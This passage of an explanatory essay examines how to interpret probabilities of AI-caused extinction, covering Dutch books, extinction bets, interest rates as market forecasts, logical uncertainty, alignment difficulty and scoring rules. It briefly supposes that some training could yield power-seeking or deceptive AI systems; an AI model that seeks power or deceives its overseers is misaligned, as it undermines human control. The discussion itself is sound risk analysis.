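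The betting interpretation also gives people a reason to obey the rules of probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial. A bookmaker sells her two tickets for 51 cents each, one that pays $1 if the claim is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. She spends $1.02 and gets back $1, so she is certain to lose two cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

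Breaking the rule for adding probabilities has the same result. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 20% chance that Congress will first pass a law to license AI developers in 2027, a 15% chance that it will first do so in 2028, and a 45% chance that it will first do so in one of those two years. The last figure should be 35%, the sum of the other two. A bookmaker sells her the two-year ticket for 45 cents and buys the one-year tickets from her for 20 and 15 cents. If the law passes in either year, she collects $1 on the two-year ticket and pays out $1 on the ticket for that year. If it passes in neither, no ticket pays. She loses 10 cents in both cases. If her prices had obeyed the rules of probability, no bookmaker could have guaranteed her a loss.

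Ramsey mentioned Dutch books only in passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and philosophers still debate what he meant to show with them. Losing money is a practical failing, and it doesn't obviously make a belief irrational. The best answer is probably that the loss exposes an inconsistency. Clara values her two one-year tickets together differently from the two-year ticket, although they pay exactly the same.

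Ramsey also doubted that money was a good way to measure belief. An extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people enjoy gambling while others hate it. He therefore wanted to measure how much people value outcomes before measuring their beliefs. He started with claims he called ethically neutral, meaning that the person doesn't care for its own sake whether they are true. The claim that a coin will land heads is usually ethically neutral, but the claim that humans will go extinct is clearly not, because people care about extinction itself.

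### A ticket that nobody can cash

Omar's credence that AI will kill everyone within ten years is 10.8%. By de Finetti's definition, he should be willing to pay $10.80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. But if it happens, he will be dead, and so will everyone he might have left the money to. The ticket is therefore worth nothing to him, whatever his credence. He should also be happy to sell such tickets at any price above zero, because nobody will ever collect from him.

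Suppose another ticket pays $100 if humanity survives the ten years, and buyers of either ticket pay for it only at the end. Omar should be willing to pay up to $100 for the survival ticket, since he has to pay only if he also collects the $100. His prices for the two tickets are then $0 and $100. They add up to $100, so no bookmaker can exploit them, but every other self-interested bettor should name the same prices, whether they expect extinction or think it absurd.

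Comparing the ticket with a lottery doesn't help. For ordinary events, an experimenter can offer a person a choice between $100 if the event happens and $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn, then vary the share of red balls until she has no preference. That share is her credence, however much she values $100. With extinction, only the urn ticket can pay Omar money he will live to spend. Even if just 1% of the balls are red, he has about a 0.9% chance of drawing red and surviving to spend the $100. He will prefer the urn until it contains no red balls, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that his credence in extinction is zero.

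### What choices leave open

The economist Robert Aumann raised a similar problem in letters to Leonard Savage, whose theory derives a person's probabilities from their choices. In Aumann's example, Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) asks what a decision theorist could learn about Smith's beliefs by offering him bets on the result.

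Suppose Smith thinks a woman he loves has a 50% chance of dying. If her death would devastate him so much that money no longer mattered, he would never bet on it, and Savage's method would put his credence in her death at zero. If he would instead enjoy money half as much after her death, the method would put his credence at one third.

If her death would make him more cautious, his bets might not even show which of two events he thinks more likely. Suppose x dollars are worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. He thinks there is a 50% chance that she dies and a 10% chance that she survives and goes home within a week, and he can bet on either. With a $100 prize, the bet on her going home is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a $9 prize, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so his preference reverses although his beliefs haven't changed.

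Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the difficulty is general. Suppose a person chooses whatever maximises

the sum, over every state s, of P(s) × U(x, s),

where P(s) is her credence in the state and U(x, s) is the value to her of getting x in that state. Pick any positive number for each state, multiply P(s) by it and divide U(x, s) by it. The products don't change. If we then rescale the new probabilities so that they add up to 1, every choice she makes stays the same. Her choices therefore determine the products but not the probabilities. Someone who thinks Smith's wife is 50% likely to die, and would value money half as much afterwards, bets exactly like someone who gives her death one third and would value money just as much. Economists usually settle the matter by assuming that money is worth the same in every state.

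According to Baccelli, we can safely draw only one conclusion about a person's credences without that assumption. If her choices depend on what she would get in some state, she must give that state a probability above zero. Bets for money don't support even that conclusion about extinction, because her choices don't depend on what she would win if it happened.

Savage replied that Aumann had described the prizes badly. Smith's prize is really "$50 and she has died" or "$50 and she has lived", rather than just $50. But Savage's theory then requires Smith to have preferences about impossible bets, such as one that pays "$50 and she has lived" even if she dies. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking Smith to compare imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, for example a 30% chance of "$50 and she has lived". From his answers we can learn how much he values money in each case, and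 then work out his beliefs from his real bets. This works if her death would make him cautious or make him enjoy money less. If he would be too devastated to care about money, we can tell this apart from his thinking her death impossible, but we can't determine how likely he thinks it is, and extinction bets have the same problem.

Baccelli (2019) argues in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the problem can sometimes be solved even when the person cannot influence the outcome, and that some models of belief are more exposed to it than others.

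### Paying the pessimist first

People can still bet on extinction if the optimist pays the pessimist in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, paid him $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote and Caplan (2017) published, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth. Caplan also wins if somebody in full control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world.

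If Yudkowsky doesn't mind when he gets his money, he breaks even when $100 equals $200 times the probability of having to repay it, which is at a 50% probability of doom. But most people would rather have money now than in thirteen years. With a yearly discount rate of r, the break-even probability is

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

| Yearly discount rate, after inflation | Probability of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
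|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

A borrower with a discount rate of 5.5% should accept these terms even if he is sure that the world won't end. Caplan regards the bet as mainly a prediction that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates will stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without betting. He thought such high rates were very unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario.

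The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. Other readers pointed out that Caplan was also betting that Yudkowsky, or his estate, would remember the debt and pay it. If Yudkowsky expects a 10% chance of not repaying even if the world survives, his break-even probability at a 2% discount rate falls from 35% to 28%. One reader suspected that the chance of default was linked to Yudkowsky's devotion to his thesis. A person who expects the world to end has less reason to save for repayment.

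Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet doesn't show that his probability was above 35% or any other figure in the table. He said in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. He wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak by getting him to bet on the world's survival, and he said the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

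*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) announced the same kind of bet with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. Because the debt doubles in less than four years, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at 19% a year or more after inflation. With a 2% discount rate, he breaks even if the probability of the world ending by then is about 46%. His acceptance is better evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's, since he would have to be very impatient to take such a loan for that reason alone. It isn't conclusive, because $250 is a small price for drawing attention to a cause.

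### Why don't the pessimists borrow?

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that people who took such views seriously obviously would. How much they should borrow depends on their probability. Suppose somebody doesn't care when she spends her money, expects extinction within T years with probability p, and can take out a loan that she repays in one sum after T years. The highest real interest rate she should accept is

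(1 / (1 − p))^(1/T) − 1.

At Hubinger's probability of 10% over ten years, a borrower should pay at most about 1.1% interest a year, which is lower than the rate on almost any loan a private person can get. Even at 50%, her limit would be about 7%. At 90%, it would rise to 26%, and Caplan's challenge would become much harder to answer.

Even someone who puts the probability of extinction at 90% faces practical obstacles to borrowing heavily. Banks limit how much they lend to a person with an ordinary income, and they usually want monthly repayments from the start, so she can't put off repaying until after the predicted disaster. If she spends everything, she will be bankrupt in the 10% of cases where the world survives and she still needs money. She might also prefer to put her time and savings into preventing the disaster, or find that a year of luxury isn't worth much more to her than an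 ordinary year. Her failure to borrow heavily is therefore evidence about all of these things as well as her credence.

### Interest rates as a poll of investors

One person's borrowing may be hard to interpret, but interest rates reflect the decisions of millions of borrowers and lenders. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that these rates show whether investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be dead in twenty years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to make them very rich. In either case, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. Yet real interest rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low. They conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely in that time or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come. The second possibility contradicts the efficient market hypothesis (the EMH of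 the title), which holds that prices already reflect the available information.

A textbook formula that descends from Ramsey's work on saving shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth in consumption.

The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and economists often set it to 2. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1.05% a year, so if all investors came to share that estimate, real rates would rise by only about one percentage point. With γ at 2, an extra half point of expected growth would have the same effect. A 50% chance of extinction in ten years would add almost seven points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth or an extinction risk that high, but much weaker evidence against a risk of 10%.

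*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the three economists' academic version of the argument, proposes using financial prices to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. It finds that real interest rates are higher in countries where people expect more growth. This supports the theory's claim about growth, but there is no comparable record of countries whose people expected extinction.

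Interest rates may not respond as the theory predicts. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth that gives people more of what they already have makes an extra dollar less valuable, but growth that brings new things to buy, such as drugs that add decades to life, might make them want to save. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Interest rates rise substantially beforehand in this model, so high rates wouldn't necessarily mean that people feared extinction. Uncertainty about future income, however, can lower rates because people save more as a precaution.

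Under the simple theory, bond yields, the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices, should rise if faster AI progress makes investors expect either riches or extinction. More recent evidence is hard to reconcile with this. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tracked American government bonds around each of 30 release dates for major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 dates when forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their predictions of general AI earlier.

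In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release lowered investors' yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 percentage points, or else lowered expected growth by half as much. The extreme outcomes include both extinction and a world so rich that nobody needs money. It would be strange if better AI models had reassured investors about extinction. Another explanation is that the gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save a lot and buy bonds. Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these mechanisms with their data.

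### Why market prices put extinction at zero

Traders often convert prices into risk-neutral probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays $1 next year if some event happens. If the ticket costs 30% as much as a guaranteed dollar next year, the event's risk-neutral probability is 30%. A 30% credence in the event would justify that price if a dollar were worth the same whether or not the event happened. But people pay more for money that arrives when they badly need it, which is why homeowners buy fire insurance that costs more than their average losses. A risk-neutral probability therefore combines how likely an event is with how much a dollar would be worth if it happened.

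Suppose all investors hold the credences in the second column of this table. Multiplying each credence by the value of an extra dollar gives the risk-neutral probability. (The products happen to add up to 1. If they didn't, we would divide each by their sum.)

| Future | Investors' credence | Value of an extra dollar | Risk-neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 20% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Ordinary growth | 60% | 1 | 60% |
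| Disaster with survivors | 10% | 3 | 30% |
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | 0% |

Risk-neutral probabilities make the disaster with survivors look three times as likely as investors think it is, and they would put extinction at zero whatever investors believed.

The risk of extinction lowers the price of a guaranteed dollar next year, because investors pay less for money they may not live to spend. But it lowers the price of every other payment due at that date in the same proportion. If two bonds mature on the same day and the probability of extinction before then rises from zero to 10%, both lose 10% of their value and the ratio between their prices stays the same. Andrews and Farboodi used this fact to test whether extinction risk explains the fall in yields. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same date, and at longer maturities the price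 ratio changed around AI releases. So a change in the probability of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

### Credence without extinction bets

Many philosophers connect credence to action without defining it in terms of bets. On a functionalist view, a credence is whatever state plays the right role in producing a person's choices, plans and feelings, and in determining how they respond to evidence. Betting is only one effect of that state, so a person can have a credence in extinction even though bets on it can't be collected. Omar's credence in extinction could affect which jobs he takes, how he votes and how relieved he would be by a treaty. These effects also depend on his values, so they could hardly distinguish his credence of 10.8% from one of 12%, but they can distinguish it from one of 0.001%.

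We can also ask Omar which of two events he is more confident will happen. He is less confident of extinction than of three heads in a row from a fair coin, which has a probability of 12.5%, and more confident of it than of four in a row, at 6.25%. Comparisons with other results of ten tosses would narrow his credence to a range about a tenth of a percentage point wide, if his confidence is that precise. This method involves no money, so it doesn't matter that he couldn't spend any after extinction. Economists usually prefer bets because people risk nothing by answering a question, and economists want to measure beliefs that people are ready to act on.

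A hypothetical choice can raise the stakes without using money. Suppose a machine has a known probability of ending humanity, and otherwise guarantees its survival for ten years. If Omar puts the probability of extinction in those years at 10.8%, and cares only about whether humanity survives them, he should use the machine whenever its probability of ending humanity is lower than that. But he might refuse even at 5%, because he would feel responsible for the result. Nobody can test his answer by offering him a real machine.

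People can still bet real money on events that are connected with extinction but leave people alive to collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They break even at a probability of 20% if a dollar is worth the same to them whether they win or lose. But explosive growth would probably make them richer even without the bet, so an extra dollar could be worth less to them. If it were worth only half as much, they would need a probability of one third to break even.

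Bets on related events also leave out the futures in which nobody survives to collect. Suppose a ticket pays $1 in ten years if somebody has built superintelligence by then. The buyer pays for the ticket at that time too, and a dollar is worth the same in every future with survivors. Omar gives superintelligence a 20% chance, but he expects it to kill everyone in half of those cases. He gives 10% to superintelligence with survivors and 89.2% to survival overall, so he should pay only 10/89.2 of a dollar, or about 11 cents. Ruth gives superintelligence 50% and expects extinction in a fifth of those cases, so she should pay about 45 cents. The ticket would reveal a large disagreement between two people who give almost the same probability of extinction. But both prices are lower than their credences in superintelligence, and Omar's is lower by almost half because he thinks superintelligence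 is more likely to kill everyone.

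## Probabilities for facts that are already settled, such as how hard alignment is

Omar thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it. Part of his uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet, such as whether governments will agree on limits. Another part is about how AI training works, such as whether a particular method would give a superintelligence goals that are safe for people. The answer to that question may already be fixed even though Omar doesn't know it, just as the covered coin had already landed even though Ben didn't know which side was up.

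Engineers call uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic and uncertainty that comes from chance aleatory. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) classify uncertainty as epistemic if the person building a model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. Engineers can use this definition without knowing whether physics is deterministic, but two of them may label the same uncertainty differently.

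Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty usually occur together. An engineer can't know how strong the wind will be on a given day in 2040. She also has to estimate the long-term wind pattern from limited records, and more records would improve her estimate. Li compares this to "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality" in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*.

The chance of a settled fact is 0 or 1, but a credence in it can lie anywhere in between. The rules of probability still apply to that credence, since someone with inconsistent credences is open to a Dutch book even if the answer was fixed before she bet. They also apply to evidential probabilities, because evidence can't support one of several rival answers more strongly without supporting the others less.

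### Uncertainty about mathematics

Mathematics provides the purest examples because chance plays no part in them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, imagine a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who knows the program can still be unsure of its output, and can remove the doubt by reasoning alone. The paper calls this logical uncertainty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) calls an AI forecaster's version of it "computational uncertainty", since more computing would reduce it.

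Standard probability theory rules out such doubts. If A implies B, A can't be more probable than B. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit too. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, cautions that "credence" is a theoretical term. We observe people saying they don't know a digit of π, or making a stupid move at chess, but we don't directly observe that they have intermediate credences in mathematical truths.

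Betting arguments seem to support logical omniscience. If Ben pays 10 cents for a ticket on 7 and the digit is not a 7, he was bound to lose. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that such a loss shows that Ben is irrational only if he would lose in every situation he hasn't ruled out. Ben hasn't ruled out a 7, so his bet is acceptable. But he knows that exactly one of the ten digits is right, so his credences in them must still add up to 100%.

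Hacking argued that his proposal does not excuse people who never bother to think, citing a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good about the value of information. Suppose Ben can bet $10 at even odds on whether the digit is even or odd, and can choose either side. If he guesses, he gains nothing on average. If he calculates the digit first, he is sure to win $10. He should do the calculation if he values the effort at less than $10.

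This still doesn't tell Ben what his credences should be before he calculates. He could give 91% to 7 and 1% to each of the other digits without breaking Hacking's rule. Garrabrant and colleagues try to fill this gap with logical induction, which treats every mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for that sentence, and prices change daily as a slow process proves more theorems. The method requires that no trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount and using a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly.

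Suppose the price of "this digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for digit after digit. About a tenth of the known digits are 7s. If that continues, a trader who sells a share for each digit will gain an average of about 20 cents per share, and the total will grow without limit. The prices for later digits must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. The requirement also makes the prices reflect logical connections early. For example, the reasoner learns that the probabilities of "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" can't add up to more than 100%, even before anyone has run the program.

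Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce such prices. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader would not trade. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because the algorithm is very inefficient and its prices may take extremely long to become good. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using the theory to describe how one AI agent, while still looking for a proof, could estimate whether another will cooperate.

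A more basic limitation is that the theory only restricts probabilities in the long run. Changing them on any finite number of days doesn't break its requirement, so the theory doesn't determine what probability anyone should have given to a particular conjecture in 2020, or should give to "alignment is hard" today.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

Mathematicians often have to judge conjectures long before anyone proves them. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) models their opinions as a network of linked credences, in which proving a consequence of a conjecture raises confidence in the conjecture. Suppose a mathematician gives 60% to a conjecture and 80% to one of its consequences. If somebody proves the consequence, the mathematician's confidence in the conjecture should rise to 0.6/0.8, or 75%, by Bayes' rule.

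One famous question of this kind is how fast matrices, which are grids of numbers, can be multiplied. The obvious way to multiply two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. People thought for centuries this was the fastest way, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians inch closer to matrix multiplication goal* (2021). In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, and found that seven are enough. Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, his method takes about n^2.81 operations. Mathematicians write ω (omega) for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries.

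By 2024 researchers had shown that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, was below about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2. Alman and Li (2026) still described ω = 2 as "frequently conjectured". Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published a proof in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4. On 24 November it released a proof that ω can't be lower, so the exponent is exactly 2.25.

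Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that over the decades he often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that ω = 2. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had none for a higher value either.

His colleagues' confidence could still have been reasonable even though their belief was false. By the standard of logical omniscience, they and Aaronson should have been certain of 9/4 all along. A better standard is how strongly their evidence supported 2. In its favor, the upper bound had fallen a long way since Strassen, and *Breaking the Coppersmith-Winograd barrier* mentions two published conjectures that would each have implied ω = 2. But progress had nearly stopped far above 2, with the bound falling only from 2.376 to 2.371 in more than thirty years.

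Nobody had proved that ω was above 2, but this was only weak evidence that ω = 2, because such proofs are extremely hard to find. Aaronson had never expected one to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in computer science. Suppose a researcher gave ω = 2 a 50% chance, and thought there was a 95% chance that nobody would have proved ω was higher yet, even if it was. The lack of a proof should then have raised her probability for ω = 2 to only about 51%.

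A credence of 70% in ω = 2 therefore seems defensible, but 99% does not, because there was too little evidence for so much confidence. The surprising result alone doesn't make 99% unreasonable, since some claims that deserve 99% credence turn out to be false.

Some other widely held beliefs about mathematics have turned out to be right, and others wrong. In 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians already believed. They also disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, mathematicians had widely believed for decades that no arrangement could produce many more such pairs than a square grid.

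### How researchers describe the difficulty of alignment

The difficulty of alignment is less well defined than a digit of π, because it depends on what sort of AI people build and how they train it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real danger, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people can't make very powerful AI safe. Anthropic didn't claim to know which scenario is true, and aimed for research that would be useful in all three. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands them into a more detailed scale.

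Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) revisits several ways that AI could become misaligned. He thinks it increasingly unlikely that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce a model with coherent bad goals. He had earlier given a 20 to 25% chance of catastrophe from a different kind of training, which rewards AI systems for results on long tasks that involve influencing the world. Such training might favour systems that seek resources and power.

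This estimate combines different kinds of uncertainty. Whether a given amount of such training would produce power-seeking systems may already be settled, but developers have some control over how much of it they do.

### What a shared difficulty does to repeated attempts

Suppose Priya is sure that alignment is easy, medium or hard, and gives these answers 50%, 30% and 20%. She thinks that an attempt to align a superintelligence would fail with probability 1% if alignment is easy, 20% if it is medium and 90% if it is hard. The probability that one attempt fails is

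0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.245.

If two attempts were independent, they would both fail with probability 0.245², or about 6%. But they face the same difficulty. If the attempts are independent once the difficulty is given, the probability that both fail is

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.174.

A first failure would be strong evidence that alignment is hard. It would raise Priya's credence in "hard" from 20% to 73% and nearly triple her probability that the next attempt fails, from 24.5% to 71%. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn engineers that uncertainty about a shared condition makes events depend on one another, and that an engineer who treats this uncertainty as independent chance in each event may overlook the dependence.

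It can make the total risk higher or lower, depending on whether people can recover from a failure. If laboratories can safely detect a failed attempt and start again, disaster happens only if every attempt fails. If the first failure kills everyone, every attempt has to succeed for people to survive. The table compares Priya's model with independent attempts that each fail with probability 24.5%.

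| Attempts | All fail, Priya's model | All fail, independent | At least one fails, Priya's model | At least one fails, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 6.0% | 31.6% | 43.0% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.1% | 57.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.00008% | 51.6% | 94.0% |

With ten chances to start again, assuming that the attempts are independent makes failure look almost impossible, but failure still has a probability of 7% in Priya's model. If no failure is survivable, assuming independence exaggerates the danger, because alignment may be easy enough for all ten attempts to succeed.

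Real attempts might be more alike than Priya assumes. Laboratories that copy one another's methods could share a mistake even if alignment is only moderately difficult. They might also learn from a failure they survive, which would make the next attempt safer than it is in her model.

### What research is worth

Research can reduce the risk by making attempts safer. If it lowered the probability of failure by ten percentage points in only the medium case, Priya's total would fall by three points. The same improvement in only the hard case would lower her total by two points.

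Research can also help by revealing how difficult alignment is. Suppose a government must either allow one attempt or make everyone wait. It scores success as 100, failure as 0 and waiting as 60, and shares Priya's credences. An attempt has an expected score of 75.5, so the government allows it. If research revealed the difficulty first, the government would go ahead in the easy and medium cases and wait in the hard one:

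0.5 × 99 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 85.5.

The research raises the expected score by ten points and cuts the probability of a failed attempt from 24.5% to 6.5%. As with Ben and the digit of π, it is worth doing if the expected gain is more than the government gives up to do it. If the government instead knew that every attempt had a 24.5% chance of failing, with no hidden difficulty to discover, the research would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing if waiting scored below 10, because the government would then allow the attempt whatever the research found.

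A less reliable test can still help. Suppose it raises an alarm in 80% of hard cases and 10% of the others. If the government waits whenever it does, its expected score is about 81, so the test is worth a little over half as much as knowing the difficulty.

But such a test may be hard to devise. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. If today's models would pass a safety test equally often whether alignment was easy, medium or hard, a pass should leave Priya's credences at 50%, 30% and 20%.

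## Whether a single probability can be right or wrong

Priya estimated a 24.5% chance that an attempt to align a superintelligence would fail. The outcome of the attempt may not show whether she was right, because 24.5% is compatible with both success and failure. Cosmos Institute raises this problem for every p(doom). Someone who says 30% can point to the other 70% if AI goes well and to the 30% if it ends in catastrophe.

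The essay contrasts such numbers with a figure from John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, anyone checking the records could have found the mistake. The essay argues that a p(doom) only has to be consistent with the speaker's other probabilities, so no fact could make it wrong, and it therefore gives us no information about the world. Cosmos Institute would rather have researchers make conjectures that can fail, for example that a particular kind of training will make models deceptive.

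### How much one outcome can show

No outcome strictly refutes a probability of 30%. Parish records couldn't strictly refute a probability of 36% either, since an unusually healthy run of children is always possible, but they could make the figure very hard to believe. A single outcome can also make a probability harder to believe, though usually by much less.

Suppose Maya gives a 10% probability to extinction by AI before September 2036, and Leo gives 1%. Ben trusts them equally, in the sense that he is 50% confident that each number is the right one to use. If humanity survives, Leo will have given that outcome 99% and Maya 90%. By Bayes' rule, Ben's trust in Leo should become

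0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.524.

Ten years of survival would therefore raise his trust in Leo only from 50% to about 52%. If Maya and Leo had given the same two numbers for 31 unrelated dangers, and none had occurred, his trust in Leo would have reached 95%. Extinction would justify raising his trust in Maya to 91%, but he would not be alive to do so.

Cosmos Institute goes too far when it also says that no observation or outcome could settle a dispute between someone at 95% and someone at 50%. If both numbers had the same deadline and humanity survived it, Ben's trust in the person at 50% would rise from 50% to 91%. Survival would be even stronger evidence against Yampolskiy's 99.99%, but the reported figure has no deadline. The essay's argument is much stronger for low numbers such as Maya's and Leo's, because survival would barely favor one over the other.

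People can also criticise a probability without waiting for the outcome. Someone who gives 30% to extinction by AI before 2036 but only 20% to existential catastrophe from AI by then has broken the rules of probability, because extinction is a kind of existential catastrophe. This criticism requires only that the person has other credences to compare, so it applies to one-off events as easily as to coin tosses. But it doesn't show which of the two numbers is wrong, and it allows any p(doom) from 0 to 100% if the person's other credences are consistent with it.

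### Closeness to the truth

A credence is more accurate the closer it comes to the truth, if we count an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Scoring rules measure the distance. For a stated probability x, the Brier score is

(1 − x)² if the event happens, and x² if it doesn't.

The logarithmic score is

−ln x if the event happens, and −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't.

Both are penalties, so a lower score is better.

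Both rules are also proper, which means that people expect the lowest penalty when they state their real credence. If a person's credence is p and she states x, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change the last term, and (x − p)² is smallest when x equals p. Her expected logarithmic score, −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), falls as x increases towards p and rises once x passes p, so again she does best by stating p.

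Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty for a forecast of x is its distance from the truth, which is 1 − x if the event happens and x if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying 0%, so she could lower her expected penalty by understating her credence.

The table gives Maya's and Leo's scores, and the scores to expect if the chance of extinction is 10%.

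| Forecast and rule | Extinction | Survival | Expected score if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (10%), Brier | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| Leo (1%), Brier | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| Maya (10%), logarithmic | 2.303 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| Leo (1%), logarithmic | 4.605 | 0.010 | 0.470 |

If the chance is 10%, Maya has the better expected score under both rules. But there is a 90% chance that humanity survives and Leo gets the better actual score, so one good score is weak evidence that a forecaster estimated the chance correctly.

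The two rules differ most near the ends of the scale. If AI destroyed humanity, Andreessen's 0% would get a Brier score of 1, which is not much worse than Leo's, but its logarithmic score would be infinite.

A probability has a definite accuracy as long as the event either happens or doesn't. This is true of every p(doom) with a clear outcome and deadline, even if nobody survives to calculate it. If humanity survives, 30% was further from the truth than 10%, so in one sense a p(doom) can be wrong about the world. But only 0% or 100% can be perfectly accurate, so this standard measures how far off 30% was and can't show that it was exactly right.

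Ben Levinstein raises a difficulty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). How much we care about accuracy on a question can depend on the outcome, and a score that allows for this may stop being proper. Suppose Maya thinks accuracy matters ten times as much in futures where extinction happens, and multiplies the Brier penalty by ten in those futures. She would then minimize her expected penalty by reporting 53%, even though her credence is 10%.

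### The accuracy argument for coherence

Dutch book arguments for the probability rules depend on bets, so they fit poorly with events after which nobody could collect the winnings. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument based on accuracy instead.

Suppose Clara gives 20% to extinction and 70% to survival, which add up to only 90%. Adding the Brier scores of her two credences gives 1.13 if humanity dies out and 0.13 if it survives. If she had given 25% and 75%, the totals would have been 1.125 and 0.125, so she would have been closer to the truth in both cases.

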